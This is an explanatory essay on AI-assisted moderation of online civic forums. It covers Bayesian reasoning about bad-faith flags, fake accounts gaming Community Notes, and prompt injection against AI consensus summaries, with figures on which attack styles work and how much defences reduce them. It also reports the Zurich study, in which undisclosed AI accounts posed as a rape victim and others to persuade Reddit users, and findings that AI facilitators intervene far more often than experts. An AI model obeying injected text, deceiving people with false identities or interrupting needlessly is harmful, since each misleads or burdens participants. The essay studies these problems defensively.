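The rules of r/changemyview cover both motive and conduct. Moderators can easily check whether a poster replied within three hours, but they can't see whether the poster is open to persuasion. They can also see whether the poster awarded any deltas, which mark replies that changed the poster's view. But a poster who never awards one may be closed-minded or may have heard only weak arguments, and moderators would have to read the replies to find out.

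An AI moderator should follow the forum's ban on bad-faith accusations in its own public messages. It should tell a participant "You haven't said what you think of the study," which they can answer or correct, rather than "You seem to be sealioning," which invites an argument about their character.

People find it harder to agree on rules about openness than on rules about insults. *Norm violations in online discourse* argues that moderators should target breaches of norms, and it distinguishes civil norms from epistemic ones, which concern how people handle evidence and knowledge. Users mostly agreed on whether to remove uncivil comments but disagreed widely about epistemic breaches. Ignoring an answer is an epistemic breach, so even a careful case against the polite man may not convince other participants.

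Moderators also risk enforcing standards their members do not share. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues note in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* that few mechanisms exist to ensure that moderators' rules reflect the community's values.

A town forum should not copy the openness rule unchanged. The angry resident, who needs the parking space to get her father to the clinic, may have no intention of changing her mind about it. But she can still give her reasons and respond to a suggestion that the council put a disabled bay around the corner. A forum can ask for this without requiring her to be open to persuasion.

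### Why three flags are not three pieces of evidence

Since one flag is unreliable, a forum might wait for several. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what this would achieve if each flag were independent of the others. It is simplest to work in odds, meaning the probability that a participant is acting in bad faith divided by the probability that they are not:

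new odds = old odds × (chance of a flag if in bad faith ÷ chance of a flag if in good faith)

Suppose that 5% of participants are acting in bad faith. This is a reasonable figure to try because *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 4% to 6% of Reddit comments break norms. But the estimate covers comments rather than people, and it includes many breaches unrelated to bad faith. Moderators removed only about one in ten of the norm-breaking comments in 2020, so removal counts can greatly understate misconduct.

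The starting odds of bad faith are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. At the error rates that Chen and colleagues measured on Twitter/X, each flag multiplies the odds by 0.93 ÷ 0.1825, or about 5.1. One flag raises the probability of bad faith from 5% to 21%, a second to 58%, and a third to 87%.

This calculation applies only to someone whose first three comments all drew flags. Unflagged comments are evidence too. At the same error rates, each one divides the odds by almost 12, so an unflagged fourth comment would lower the probability from 87% to about 37%.

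A moderator that only counts flags will punish people for taking part often. If its mistakes were random, a sincere participant who posted 20 comments would have about a 73% chance of getting at least three false flags.

An AI moderator's mistakes are systematic. If a model misreads someone's dialect as aggressive, it may misread every comment that person writes. A second flag would then repeat the first mistake and add no evidence.

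Suppose the model always flags one sincere participant in 20 because of how they write, and flags other sincere participants at random, at a rate that keeps the overall false-positive rate at 18%. The table compares this case with the simple calculation.

| Flags on consecutive comments | Probability of bad faith if all errors are random | Probability if the model always misreads one sincere participant in 20 |
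|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 58% | 40% |
| 3 | 87% | 45% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

In a forum of 1,000 participants with 50 in bad faith, the third row means that about 40 of those 50 would receive three consecutive flags. So would about 48 sincere people whom the model always misreads, and two or three other sincere people whom it misreads by chance. Fewer than half of the people with three flags would be in bad faith.

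After ten flags in a row, the probability of bad faith is lower still. The model occasionally misses a bad-faith participant's comment, so only about 24 of those 50 people would be flagged all ten times, along with all the innocent people it always misreads. A forum that treats a long run of flags as near-certain proof would be most confident about a group in which two-thirds are innocent.

Dialect is only one possible cause of repeated errors. The CNN.com results suggest that a bad mood or a hostile thread can also produce several flags in a row. Checking the flags with a second model may not help, because it may have learned to misclassify the same people's comments.

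### Asking a question instead

A clarifying question can draw out information missing from the flagged comment. If a moderator asks the angry resident why she thinks the council decided a year ago, she may point to the minutes of a meeting. The polite man can explain what he still finds unconvincing about the traffic study.

A participant's reply is better evidence than another flag only if whoever judges it understands it. A model that misread the participant's dialect before may misread it again in the reply. A human who knows the dialect could judge the reply instead. The forum could also limit the model to a narrower task, such as checking whether the reply addresses the question.

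An experiment on Reddit gives a rough idea of what moderators can learn from users' answers and silence. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested a system for handling appeals against permanent bans from r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. Over four months in 2022, 880 people appealed. The researchers randomly assigned 442 of them to fill in a form before a human moderator would see their appeal. The form asked them to describe their behaviour and what they might do differently, explain the broken rule in their own words, and pick which of five sample comments the community should allow.

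The form took a median of just under five minutes, but only 131 people completed it. Of the people whose original appeals software had classified as toxic, 8.7% completed the form, compared with 32.7% of the others. Moderators granted 42 appeals in the group asked to complete the form and 48 in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The form therefore seems to have deterred few people whose appeals would have succeeded.

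These completion rates also show that giving up on the form is weak evidence of a toxic appeal. About 91% of the people with toxic appeals gave up, but so did 67% of the others. Giving up therefore multiplied the odds that an appeal was toxic by only about 1.4, while completing the form divided them by nearly four.

Toxicity differs from bad faith, and people appealing a ban differ from people in a town forum. But if the same ratios applied, a participant with a 21% chance of acting in bad faith after one flag would have about a 27% chance after ignoring a question and about a 7% chance after answering it. A moderator would then learn much more from an answer than from silence.

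Sincere people have many reasons not to answer. Atreja and colleagues point out that their English-language form may have discouraged people with another first language. Others may not understand what they did wrong. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they did not know why moderators had banned them, although the ban message gave the reason. The researchers then changed the form so that people had to copy out the reason first.

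People can also rehearse their answers. One moderator told Atreja and colleagues that once people work out which answers an automated system accepts, they give a "planned response" and the investigation loses its value. Another had asked banned users to write at least 200 words as a sign of good faith, but a chatbot can now produce that in seconds. A question about a particular point in the thread is harder to prepare for than a standard form, although a chatbot can help answer that too.

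### Manipulators who obey every rule

A patient manipulator can pass all these tests by replying on time, thanking people for their evidence and apologising when a moderator challenges him. Hardaker's definition of a troller as someone who poses as a sincere member of the group allows for this skill. If moderators judge only conduct, they may punish clumsy people and let skilled deceivers continue.

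Wikipedia's moderators take purpose into account. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil explain that moderators can block an account indefinitely if its owner clearly uses it in bad faith, and that they use temporary blocks for people who seem to be potentially valuable members who are behaving badly for a while. A forum that ignored purpose altogether would lose this distinction, and might waste months offering repair to someone who only wanted an audience.

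The political theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to worry less about hidden motives. In his work on constitutional assemblies, he argued that public debate constrains even selfish speakers, an effect he called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Such speakers can rarely win support by saying that a proposal benefits them, so they have to argue that it serves the common good. They then cannot easily drop the argument when it stops suiting them. They may also have to settle for less than they want, because an argument that fits a speaker's interests too perfectly arouses suspicion.

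A car park owner might oppose the bus lane because he would lose customers, but argue in the forum that it would make life harder for disabled drivers. If another participant proposes extra disabled bays, he has to support them, explain why they would not be enough, or publicly abandon his argument. His motive is selfish, but the forum gains a useful point about disabled access and perhaps a solution.

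Whether a participant's motive matters depends on what the organisers want from the forum. If they are collecting arguments, they can check a claim about disabled parking, for example, without knowing why he made it. If they are measuring what residents want, a false account of his own needs or opinions distorts the result, however politely he gives it. The case for judging conduct alone is therefore stronger for a debate than for a consultation that counts opinions.

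Elster's constraint also depends on an audience that can connect what a speaker says today with what they said before. It does little to restrain someone who votes without giving reasons. It also doesn't hold a lobbyist with twenty accounts to a consistent position, because he can make each argument from a different account. If each account posts only once, none will have a record of refusing repair.

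## Fake accounts, coordinated voting and manipulated summaries

A lobbyist who posts from twenty accounts deceives other participants by hiding that one person controls them all. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many identities to gain more influence than one person should have. A moderator has to compare accounts and votes to find it, because reading each comment more closely won't help.

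### Real campaigns and false crowds

Many similar posts may also come from many real people. The Computational Democracy Project argues in *Gaming Polis* that "extremism isn't gaming the system" and that a large turnout from one opinion camp is extremely valuable. Organisers may know less about these participants' views than they think, and the participants may never have had a chance to respond to other opinions.

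A forum can distinguish legitimate coordination from manipulation by asking whether each account belongs to a different person, whether that person is entitled to take part, and whether the account expresses what they really think. Twenty shopkeepers who copy a paragraph they agree with from a newsletter pass this test, even if their association told them when to post and how to vote. A lobbyist who posts through fake accounts fails it, even if every argument he posts is true. If he instead pays twenty residents to post opinions they don't hold, they also fail, but identity checks won't reveal it.

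A campaign of real people can still misrepresent the town's opinion, because bus users who never heard about the forum didn't vote. This is a flaw in the sample, not bad faith by the shopkeepers. Organisers should therefore not present participants' votes as the opinion of the whole town.

### Faking agreement between opponents

Bridging protects a forum against false accounts that all vote with one camp, but much less well against accounts that pretend to belong to the other camp. In the earlier example, 80 drivers and 20 bus users voted, and the rush-hour plan beat "Scrap the lane" by 0.39 to 0.09. Suppose the software classes the lobbyist's twenty accounts as bus users because of their other votes, and the accounts then approve "Scrap the lane" but not the rush-hour plan. Approval of "Scrap the lane" among apparent bus users rises from 2 of 20 to 22 of 40, and it wins by 0.50 to 0.20,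 though seven accounts would have been enough for it to win. False accounts could exploit guarantees for minorities in the same way, because smaller groups are easier to infiltrate.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a more elaborate form of bridging. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The core algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

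rating ≈ average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for most of the note's positive ratings, and its helpfulness score stays low. The public sees a note only if its score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

The software infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so someone can control an account's apparent viewpoint by choosing how it rates notes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 accounts that acquired a wide range of viewpoints this way. They then used real data from January 2025 to calculate how many unpublished notes a group of fewer than ten such accounts could push over the threshold.

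| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could publish |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The lower figures are based on viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached. The higher ones, including the 10.7% in the paper's abstract, are based on the full range of viewpoints among real raters. The simulated accounts could change the outcome for notes already near the threshold, but not for very poor ones.

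Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings would cost an attacker about $30, nearly all of it for the phone plans that X's identity check requires. However, they tested only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards or the extra ratings that a newly published note attracts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X's owner, so they had a close view of the system but also an interest in its reputation.

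The main proposed remedy, which X has adopted, compares a note's overall score with its score among raters X asked to rate it. X doesn't publish the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can choose which notes to rate, but they can't control which ones X asks them about. If X asked 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost of an attack from $30 to about $3,000.

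### Voting down and mass reporting

Coordinated votes can also hide a contribution. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, because nobody knows the intentions of real raters. In each run, 10,750 raters judged 20,000 notes, and some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one political side.

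When these saboteurs made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes from the targeted side and treated the other side's notes much as before. If honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, as few as 5% saboteurs could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its decisions, but enough saboteurs can change those decisions, so the filter no longer catches them.

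An attacker needs far fewer accounts to reach these percentages in a small forum. X's data from June 2025 includes about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. In a bus-lane forum with 100 real voters, the lobbyist's twenty accounts would make up 17%. The simulations don't show what effect that share would have in such a small forum, but they give organisers little reason to assume that a small minority is harmless.

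Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published from one side, which went from around 20% to around 1% in their simulations. Someone has to establish independently which side each note supports, because the attack also distorts the algorithm's estimates of bias.

Mass reporting works in a similar way. If software hides any comment that receives five reports, any five people can silence the angry resident. Twenty reports from members of one group chat are much weaker evidence than twenty from people who noticed the comment separately. A moderator should therefore use reports to decide which comments to read first, and judge each comment by the rules, however many people reported it.

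That policy protects the resident, but false reports still fill the queue and take up moderators' time. A forum could give more weight to reports from people who usually disagree with one another, though accounts with a false voting history could defeat this too. Limiting how many reports each account can file is simpler and still lets everyone report a serious breach.

### Misstating an opinion to shift the group

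Some manipulation needs only one account. A resident who would accept a rush-hour bus lane may write that she wants the lane scrapped entirely, hoping that the group statement will be a compromise between that position and everyone else's. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences". If they don't, the group statement may not reflect the real common ground.

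The researchers say the effect is hard to predict because the system is complex, but that participants who use it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. They call for deliberate attempts to break the system and for research on ways to encourage honesty. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), which simulates AI mediators that propose compromises, also leaves the problem of participants misreporting their preferences to future research, so the size of the problem is unknown.

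The method of combining opinions affects how much people gain from exaggerating. Suppose five people score two statements from 0 to 10. Four give the rush-hour plan 6 and scrapping the lane 4. The fifth person's honest scores are 3 and 7, so the rush-hour plan wins by 27 to 23. If she exaggerates and gives them 0 and 10, scrapping the lane wins by 26 to 24. Under a ranking system, her exaggeration would not change the result, because four people would still rank the rush-hour plan first.

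The Habermas Machine combines rankings, which removes this incentive. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible winners, no ranking system can remove every incentive to misstate preferences unless it lets one person decide or leaves the result to chance. The machine also predicts people's rankings from what they write, so misstating an opinion can influence both the candidate statements and the choice between them.

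A moderator could compare a participant's written opinion with how she later ranks the statements. A large difference might mean that she wrote the opinion tactically, but it might also mean that the model predicted her rankings badly or that she changed her mind, which is one purpose of deliberation. Sanctioning people for such differences would also punish those who changed their minds. It is safer to reduce the reward for exaggerating and to let participants reject a statement that doesn't represent them.

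### Text written to steer the summary

A participant can also submit text addressed to the AI instead of the other participants. In a prompt injection, a language model treats such text as an instruction and may then favour one view or ignore others. An AI that summarises opinions has to accept text from everyone, so organisers can't prevent this by restricting access.

In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on opinions from the British experiments with the Habermas Machine. They replaced one opinion in each small group with a manipulative text and asked three ordinary language models to write the group's statement. Then they checked whether the attack changed the statement's position on the proposal, which could be support, opposition or no clear position. All three models were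 vulnerable, especially when the group was evenly divided.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, extends the tests to seven models. Attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79% of unclear statements into support, compared with 58% of statements that had opposed it. Texts that sounded like commands or declared agreement impossible worked better than emotional appeals or false statistics. Attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when they favoured those of left-wing pro-independence parties, so a technical weakness can favour one political side.

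The thesis tested several layers of defence on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often a planted text changed the position of the group statement.

| Defence | Statements that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Software also reduces each opinion to a position and short reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

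The detector caught 99.3% of the planted texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet it lowered the rate by only ten percentage points. Most of the remaining changes therefore can't come from the planted texts. Each attack also removed a genuine opinion, which can change the majority in a small group, and Gudiño-Rosero notes that the models count opinions poorly. This explains why training the model to count helped most. An organiser who used only a detector would leave most of the problem in place.

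The full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of statements even when there was no attack. Attackers can also study any published detector and write texts that evade it.

These results come from small models (the largest of known size has 20 billion parameters), and larger current models may resist manipulation better. The tests also left out the Habermas Machine's simulated election and its participants' votes, either of which might reject a distorted statement. Gudiño and colleagues recommend more human checks, such as letting participants choose between summaries. They also suggest writing local statements before combining them. Tessler and colleagues describe how this could work for 1,000 residents. The AI drafts a statement for each of 100 tables of ten people, then combines the statements in two further stages. A planted text would first affect one table, whose members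 could notice that the statement doesn't match what they wrote.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview to study how well language models persuade people. The archive that moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A separate AI searched users' posting histories to infer their age, race, gender, location and politics (404 Media, *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*).

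The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject's importance justified it. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and declined to block publication. After widespread criticism, the researchers abandoned their plan to publish.

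By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, 43% of the Zurich comments claimed a personal identity or experience. A survivor's testimony about how the police treated her is evidence only if it is true, so the false identities corrupted the reasons the comments gave. They also gave members grounds to doubt the next real survivor who posts. One defence of the fake accounts is that an argument is equally good whoever makes it. That is reasonable for the car park owner who hides his selfish motive behind a true point about disabled access, but not for comments that rely on an invented experience.

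The forum's ordinary defences mostly failed. Logan MacGregor, one of its moderators, told the online-community podcast Community Signal that Reddit's filters stopped many of the accounts but 13 got through. His figures differ somewhat from those in the archive. Before he became a moderator, he recognised one account as a bot and suspected a foreign government was behind it, but he didn't report it. He doubted the moderators would have had time to investigate.

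The numbers support him. The accounts posted about 13 comments a day in a forum that he said receives tens of thousands. At 20,000 comments a day, an AI detector that caught all 13 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 200 human comments daily.

Writing style offers little help in identifying AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the AI comments cited outside sources, 65% appealed to personal experience and 93% expressed disagreement. They say human comments in earlier studies used such claims to authority much less often, but they didn't compare AI and human comments from the same threads. A resident who disagrees, cites a traffic study and describes her own bus journey would match the same profile.

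Like the Zurich experiment, the one described in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used covert automation on Reddit. Automated accounts gave awards to users. Some profiles identified themselves as bots and others posed as humans, and the researchers did not obtain users' consent. The deception was milder than in the Zurich experiment because these accounts didn't argue with anyone.

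An account can be automated without acting in bad faith. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. Most were long-lived and benevolent, including moderation tools, although the researchers warn that their data undercounts covert, malicious bots. An AI participant can also improve a discussion openly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. A forum that wants AI contributions can therefore require AI accounts to be labelled, and treat a false claim to be human as the offence.

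### What the defences cost

Rate limits are the easiest defence to implement, and they work against a few accounts that post a great deal. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines a forum for AI agents where four accounts, apparently run by one person, wrote 32.4% of all comments. A daily limit would have stopped most of that. But it wouldn't stop twenty accounts that post once each, and it would restrict residents who have a lot to say. X uses a gentler method that lets everyone keep participating. It recalculates each Community Note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires more ratings for notes that then score too low.

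Software can also look for accounts that act together, but similar wording is a poor clue. Each of the four Moltbook accounts posted more varied comments than an ordinary account does, so a search for repetitive text would have missed them. The same search would probably flag the shopkeepers who copied their newsletter. Voting patterns are more useful because a group that attacks many targets leaves a record of voting together. X checks for such patterns, but a single consultation on a bus lane may end before a record exists.

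People who genuinely agree also vote alike, so if software links twenty accounts, a moderator should ask each owner to confirm that they are a separate person before discounting any votes. Organisers also have to decide how much to reveal about their methods. The Computational Democracy Project says many ways of gaming Polis would be trivial to detect in the data, but it gives no details because it fears an arms race. X publishes its code and ratings, which makes attacks easier to plan but has also allowed outsiders to study its weaknesses.

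Identity checks address the problem of multiple accounts most directly. In *What we think about Polis*, agoracitizen.network, which is building a rival platform with its own identity checks, argues that Polis suits only trusted communities because it lets one person use several identities. A phone check like X's adds only about $3 a month to the cost of each account, which would hardly deter a lobbyist with money at stake. A council could do better by mailing a single-use code to everyone on the electoral register, but this would exclude residents who aren't on it, such as younger teenagers.

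An identity check also threatens anonymity. The angry resident might not call the councillors liars if the council can find out who she is. An independent body could verify residents and issue the codes, so that the council learns only that each account belongs to a different eligible person. Some people still won't trust the arrangement and will stay away. No identity check can stop a verified resident from misstating her opinion or pasting in a chatbot's arguments.

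Inviting participants by lot makes fake accounts almost useless, because a lobbyist can't put invented people into a draw from an official register. But it excludes everyone who isn't drawn. Tessler and colleagues describe this as part of a "trilemma" identified by James Fishkin, in which equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A small random group protects equality and deliberation but limits participation. Opening the forum to everyone gives organised groups an advantage.

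A town could combine the two by letting anyone comment and vote while also asking a randomly chosen panel of residents to vote on the same statements. It should draw the panel from the register rather than the forum's accounts. If 20 of 120 accounts are false, a random sample of the 120 will on average contain the same share of false ones. If the open vote favours scrapping the lane and the panel's vote doesn't, the organisers have a reason to look for false accounts. The difference wouldn't prove fraud, because 20 real shopkeepers who all voted could also produce it.

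## Choosing a response, from a question to a ban

Some responses need much stronger evidence than others because they do more harm if the suspicion is wrong. If twenty accounts seem to belong to one lobbyist, a moderator can ask their owners to confirm who they are on much weaker evidence than it would need to delete their votes. If the owners turn out to be twenty shopkeepers, answering will have taken each of them a minute, whereas deletion would have deprived them of their votes.

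### The range of responses

The table lists the main responses, starting with the mildest.

| Response | Effect on the participant | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Carries on as before | They deal with the comment themselves, or give up and leave |
| Ask a clarifying question | Spends a little time and gets a chance to explain | They can learn from the answer if the exchange is public |
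| Restate the rule | Learns what the forum expects, without an accusation | They learn the rule too if the reminder is public |
| Warn privately | Learns that another breach will have consequences, without public embarrassment | They see nothing and may think the moderator tolerates the breach |
| Slow or hold posts | Can still take part, but may miss the moment to reply | They get a pause but wait longer for answers |
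| Remove a comment | Loses the contribution and may leave the forum | They no longer see the insult, or the argument that came with it |
| Suspend the participant | Cannot speak or reply for a time | They lose a disrupter or a dissenter, and may become more careful about what they say |

How severe a response is depends partly on timing. Holding a post for a day is a mild step in a month-long consultation, but on the last evening it amounts to removal.

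Doing nothing is sometimes the best choice. In a 2011 guide to regulating online communities, which Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, Sara Kiesler and her co-authors recommend that members learn to ignore trolls. That may be enough for the gondola proposal. Kiesler and her co-authors also recommend graduated sanctions, which start mild and become more severe with each breach, so that an early mistake by the moderator does little harm. Graduated sanctions work badly against a lobbyist with twenty accounts, because each account gets its own first warning.

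### How sure a moderator has to be

Let p be the probability that a participant is acting in bad faith. C_wrong is the cost of acting against someone sincere, and C_miss is the cost of leaving someone in bad faith alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because it is a mistake only if the participant is sincere. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

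p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

If organisers consider a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for removing a comment is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. If a needless question is only a quarter as bad as a miss, the threshold for asking one is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 20%.

On the earlier estimates, one flag raises the probability of bad faith from 5% to 21%, which is just enough to justify asking the polite man which questions the traffic study left unanswered. Even three flags would raise it to 87% at most, which would not justify removing his comments.

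The moderator may also flag the angry resident's insults and ask her a question. If she answers by pointing to the minutes of a council meeting, the probability that she is acting in bad faith falls well below 20%, and the moderator should stop asking about her motives. The moderator can still remind her of a civility rule for using the word "liars", because anyone can see that she wrote it and the reminder doesn't require estimating her sincerity.

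The moderator could leave the twenty accounts' votes out of the provisional count until the owners confirm who they are. If wrongly holding votes for two days is half as bad as letting false votes stand, holding them is the better choice when the probability that they are false is above 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 33%. That threshold would be much higher if the council announced the result before the real shopkeepers had time to reply.

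The formula holds only if a response prevents all the harm of a miss, which a question rarely does. If a question prevents only half the harm, its threshold rises from 20% to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. A moderator should also compare the possible responses with each other. Compared with a question, removal prevents only the remaining half of the harm and is far worse for a sincere participant. On these figures, removal is better than doing nothing once the probability of bad faith passes 90%, but better than a question only above about 95%.

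The probability has to be reliable too. Organisers should check, for example, that human reviewers agree with about nine in ten of the verdicts a model gives with 90% confidence.

Weighing the harms is a value judgement, and organisers should make it before they look at any particular participant. A council can easily underrate the harm of silencing someone who calls it dishonest, and that harm extends to other people. Vuk and colleagues cite a classic experiment on peer pressure in which people often went along with a clearly wrong majority, but did so much less when even one person dissented. If a moderator removes the resident's comment, neighbours who agree with her may keep quiet. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, adds that excessive moderation can make a forum seem less fair, because people censor themselves or under-represented groups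 are excluded.

Missing a bad-faith participant can also do harm. The neighbour who found the traffic study may stop contributing if the polite man keeps wasting her time, and twenty false votes may change the council's decision. If a miss is as bad as a wrongful removal, the probability of bad faith needed to justify removal falls to 50%.

### When to step in

A 20% threshold allows many needless questions. A single question is a small nuisance, but a resident who gets five in a week may reasonably feel that the moderator is picking on her. Organisers therefore need to know how readily an AI moderator steps in.

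Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, compared the judgement of ten experts in computational social science with that of six open-weight language models. They used 721 six-comment excerpts from discussions such as Wikipedia disputes, Reddit threads, public consultations and broadcast debates. For each one, the experts and models decided whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour, do both or stay out.

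Most of the experts did not intervene in a large majority of the discussions. The models intervened much more often, mainly to offer encouragement. In 36 excerpts, not one expert agreed with the majority of the models. The researchers looked closely at the five clearest cases and found people telling stories or exchanging views with no sign of a quarrel. They suggest that the models treated neutral conversation as an opportunity for praise.

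Experts and models both rated discouragement unnecessary in most cases, so the study doesn't show that models punish people too readily. An AI moderator that keeps thanking people for sharing does less harm than one that accuses them, but it still interrupts the discussion.

The experts also disagreed with one another. In one Reddit exchange about the treatment of transgender people during the First World War, half wanted to encourage the participants and half wanted to discourage them. Some had noticed the polite, hedged comments at the start, and others had noticed the growing hostility at the end. A moderator can make the same mistake with the angry resident by reacting only to her insult or only to her point about the clinic.

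In a second test, the models predicted where real facilitators had stepped in. Some models predicted an intervention almost everywhere and others almost nowhere. Most predicted too many interventions in the Wikipedia disputes, the only set chosen for its escalating arguments. The researchers suspect that safety training makes models oversensitive to heated language. If so, an AI moderator would be most likely to interrupt too often in the kind of argument that a bus lane provokes.

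A smaller classifier, trained on past discussions, did better than the language models but still not well. On the public consultations, it found 49% of the points where a facilitator had intervened, and only 32% of the interventions it predicted were at points where the facilitator had spoken. Another facilitator might reasonably have made different choices. Such a classifier gives a probability, so organisers can raise the threshold if it interrupts too often.

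The six models were small or medium-sized and are no longer current, and newer ones may judge timing better. The excerpts also left out people's histories and each community's norms. A forum could run its own version of the test by having the AI moderator silently log when it would have spoken, then asking experienced facilitators to review the log.

Simulations are cheaper than tests with people, but they are weak evidence of how people react. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions*, had language models play ordinary users, trolls and facilitators. The discussions were less toxic with a facilitator than without one, and elaborate instructions based on social science worked little better than a simple request to keep things civil. But the simulated users put up with constant interruptions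 that would probably annoy people, and another language model scored the toxicity. The facilitators intervened at almost every opportunity, although they were told to do so only when necessary. That result is more useful because it concerns the models' own behaviour.

### What questions and facilitation can achieve

Language models can write questions that people like. In *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 write alternative replies to 100 comments that professional moderators had answered on Regulation Room, a website where the public discussed proposed US government rules. Five people rated each reply separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI replies averaged 0.80 and the professional ones 0.63.

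When other raters saw both replies side by side, the difference nearly disappeared. They preferred the professional reply in 43% of judgements and the AI reply in 41%, a gap of about six judgements out of roughly 300. They liked both in another 15%.

The researchers suspect that style explains some of the higher ratings. The AI replies were over a third longer than the professional ones. Ratings of the professional replies also depended more than ratings of the AI replies did on whether the moderator had spotted and dealt with a problem in the comment. The raters often disagreed, and none of them had taken part in the discussions. The study therefore shows what onlookers think of a moderator's reply, but not whether the reply improves the discussion.

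One of the lowest-rated professional replies shows the difference. A commenter had dismissed most food allergies as "BS" and asked whether anyone had ever died from one on a plane. The moderator replied that any data on how common or severe peanut allergies are would be useful to the transport department. Raters gave this reply an average of 0.2, partly because they found it discouraging. But the moderator ignored the insult, accused nobody and asked for the information that would have made the comment useful. A moderator might similarly ask the angry resident for the date of the meeting at which she thinks the council made up its mind.

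Questions can also change opinions. In two experiments with 5,000 participants in total, *Beyond argumentation* tested an AI that asked people to spell out the arguments for their position. This softened extreme views on whether to restrict gun ownership on mental health grounds more than reflective writing or AI help with grammar or emotions did. Some organisers would welcome that effect. But if a moderator questions only the people it suspects, and those people tend to oppose the bus lane, the questions could shift the consultation's result. Asking everyone for their reasons would avoid this bias.

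An AI can also redirect a whole discussion without singling anyone out. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, tests a method called "Dynamic Deliberation". After each round of discussion, an AI drafts statements of consensus and participants vote on them. The AI then suggests a specific focus for the next round, so that people can refine or extend any emerging agreement. Participants had more nuanced conversations, and preferred the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

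In the bus-lane forum, the second round might focus on the lane's hours and the third on where to put a disabled bay. The angry resident would have a practical proposal to respond to, and the polite man would find it harder to return to his original request for evidence. However, people with extreme views are usually sincere, so the result doesn't show that the method works on people acting in bad faith. Choosing the focus also gives the AI a great deal of influence. If it never proposes a round on whether the council has already decided, the resident's main objection is left off the agenda, even though nobody has removed a comment.

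Good discussions may need little intervention. Gelauff and colleagues describe a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to talk with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or without one on Stanford's platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. The platform handles many of a moderator's tasks with a queue, a timer and an agenda.

### Reminders, warnings and counter-replies

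Restating a rule can help before anyone has broken it. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an experiment by Nathan Matias covering 2,190 discussions on Reddit's science forum. Displaying the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions reduced harassment and increased participation. Seeing the rules hardly burdens a sincere participant, so a forum can show them to everyone from the start.

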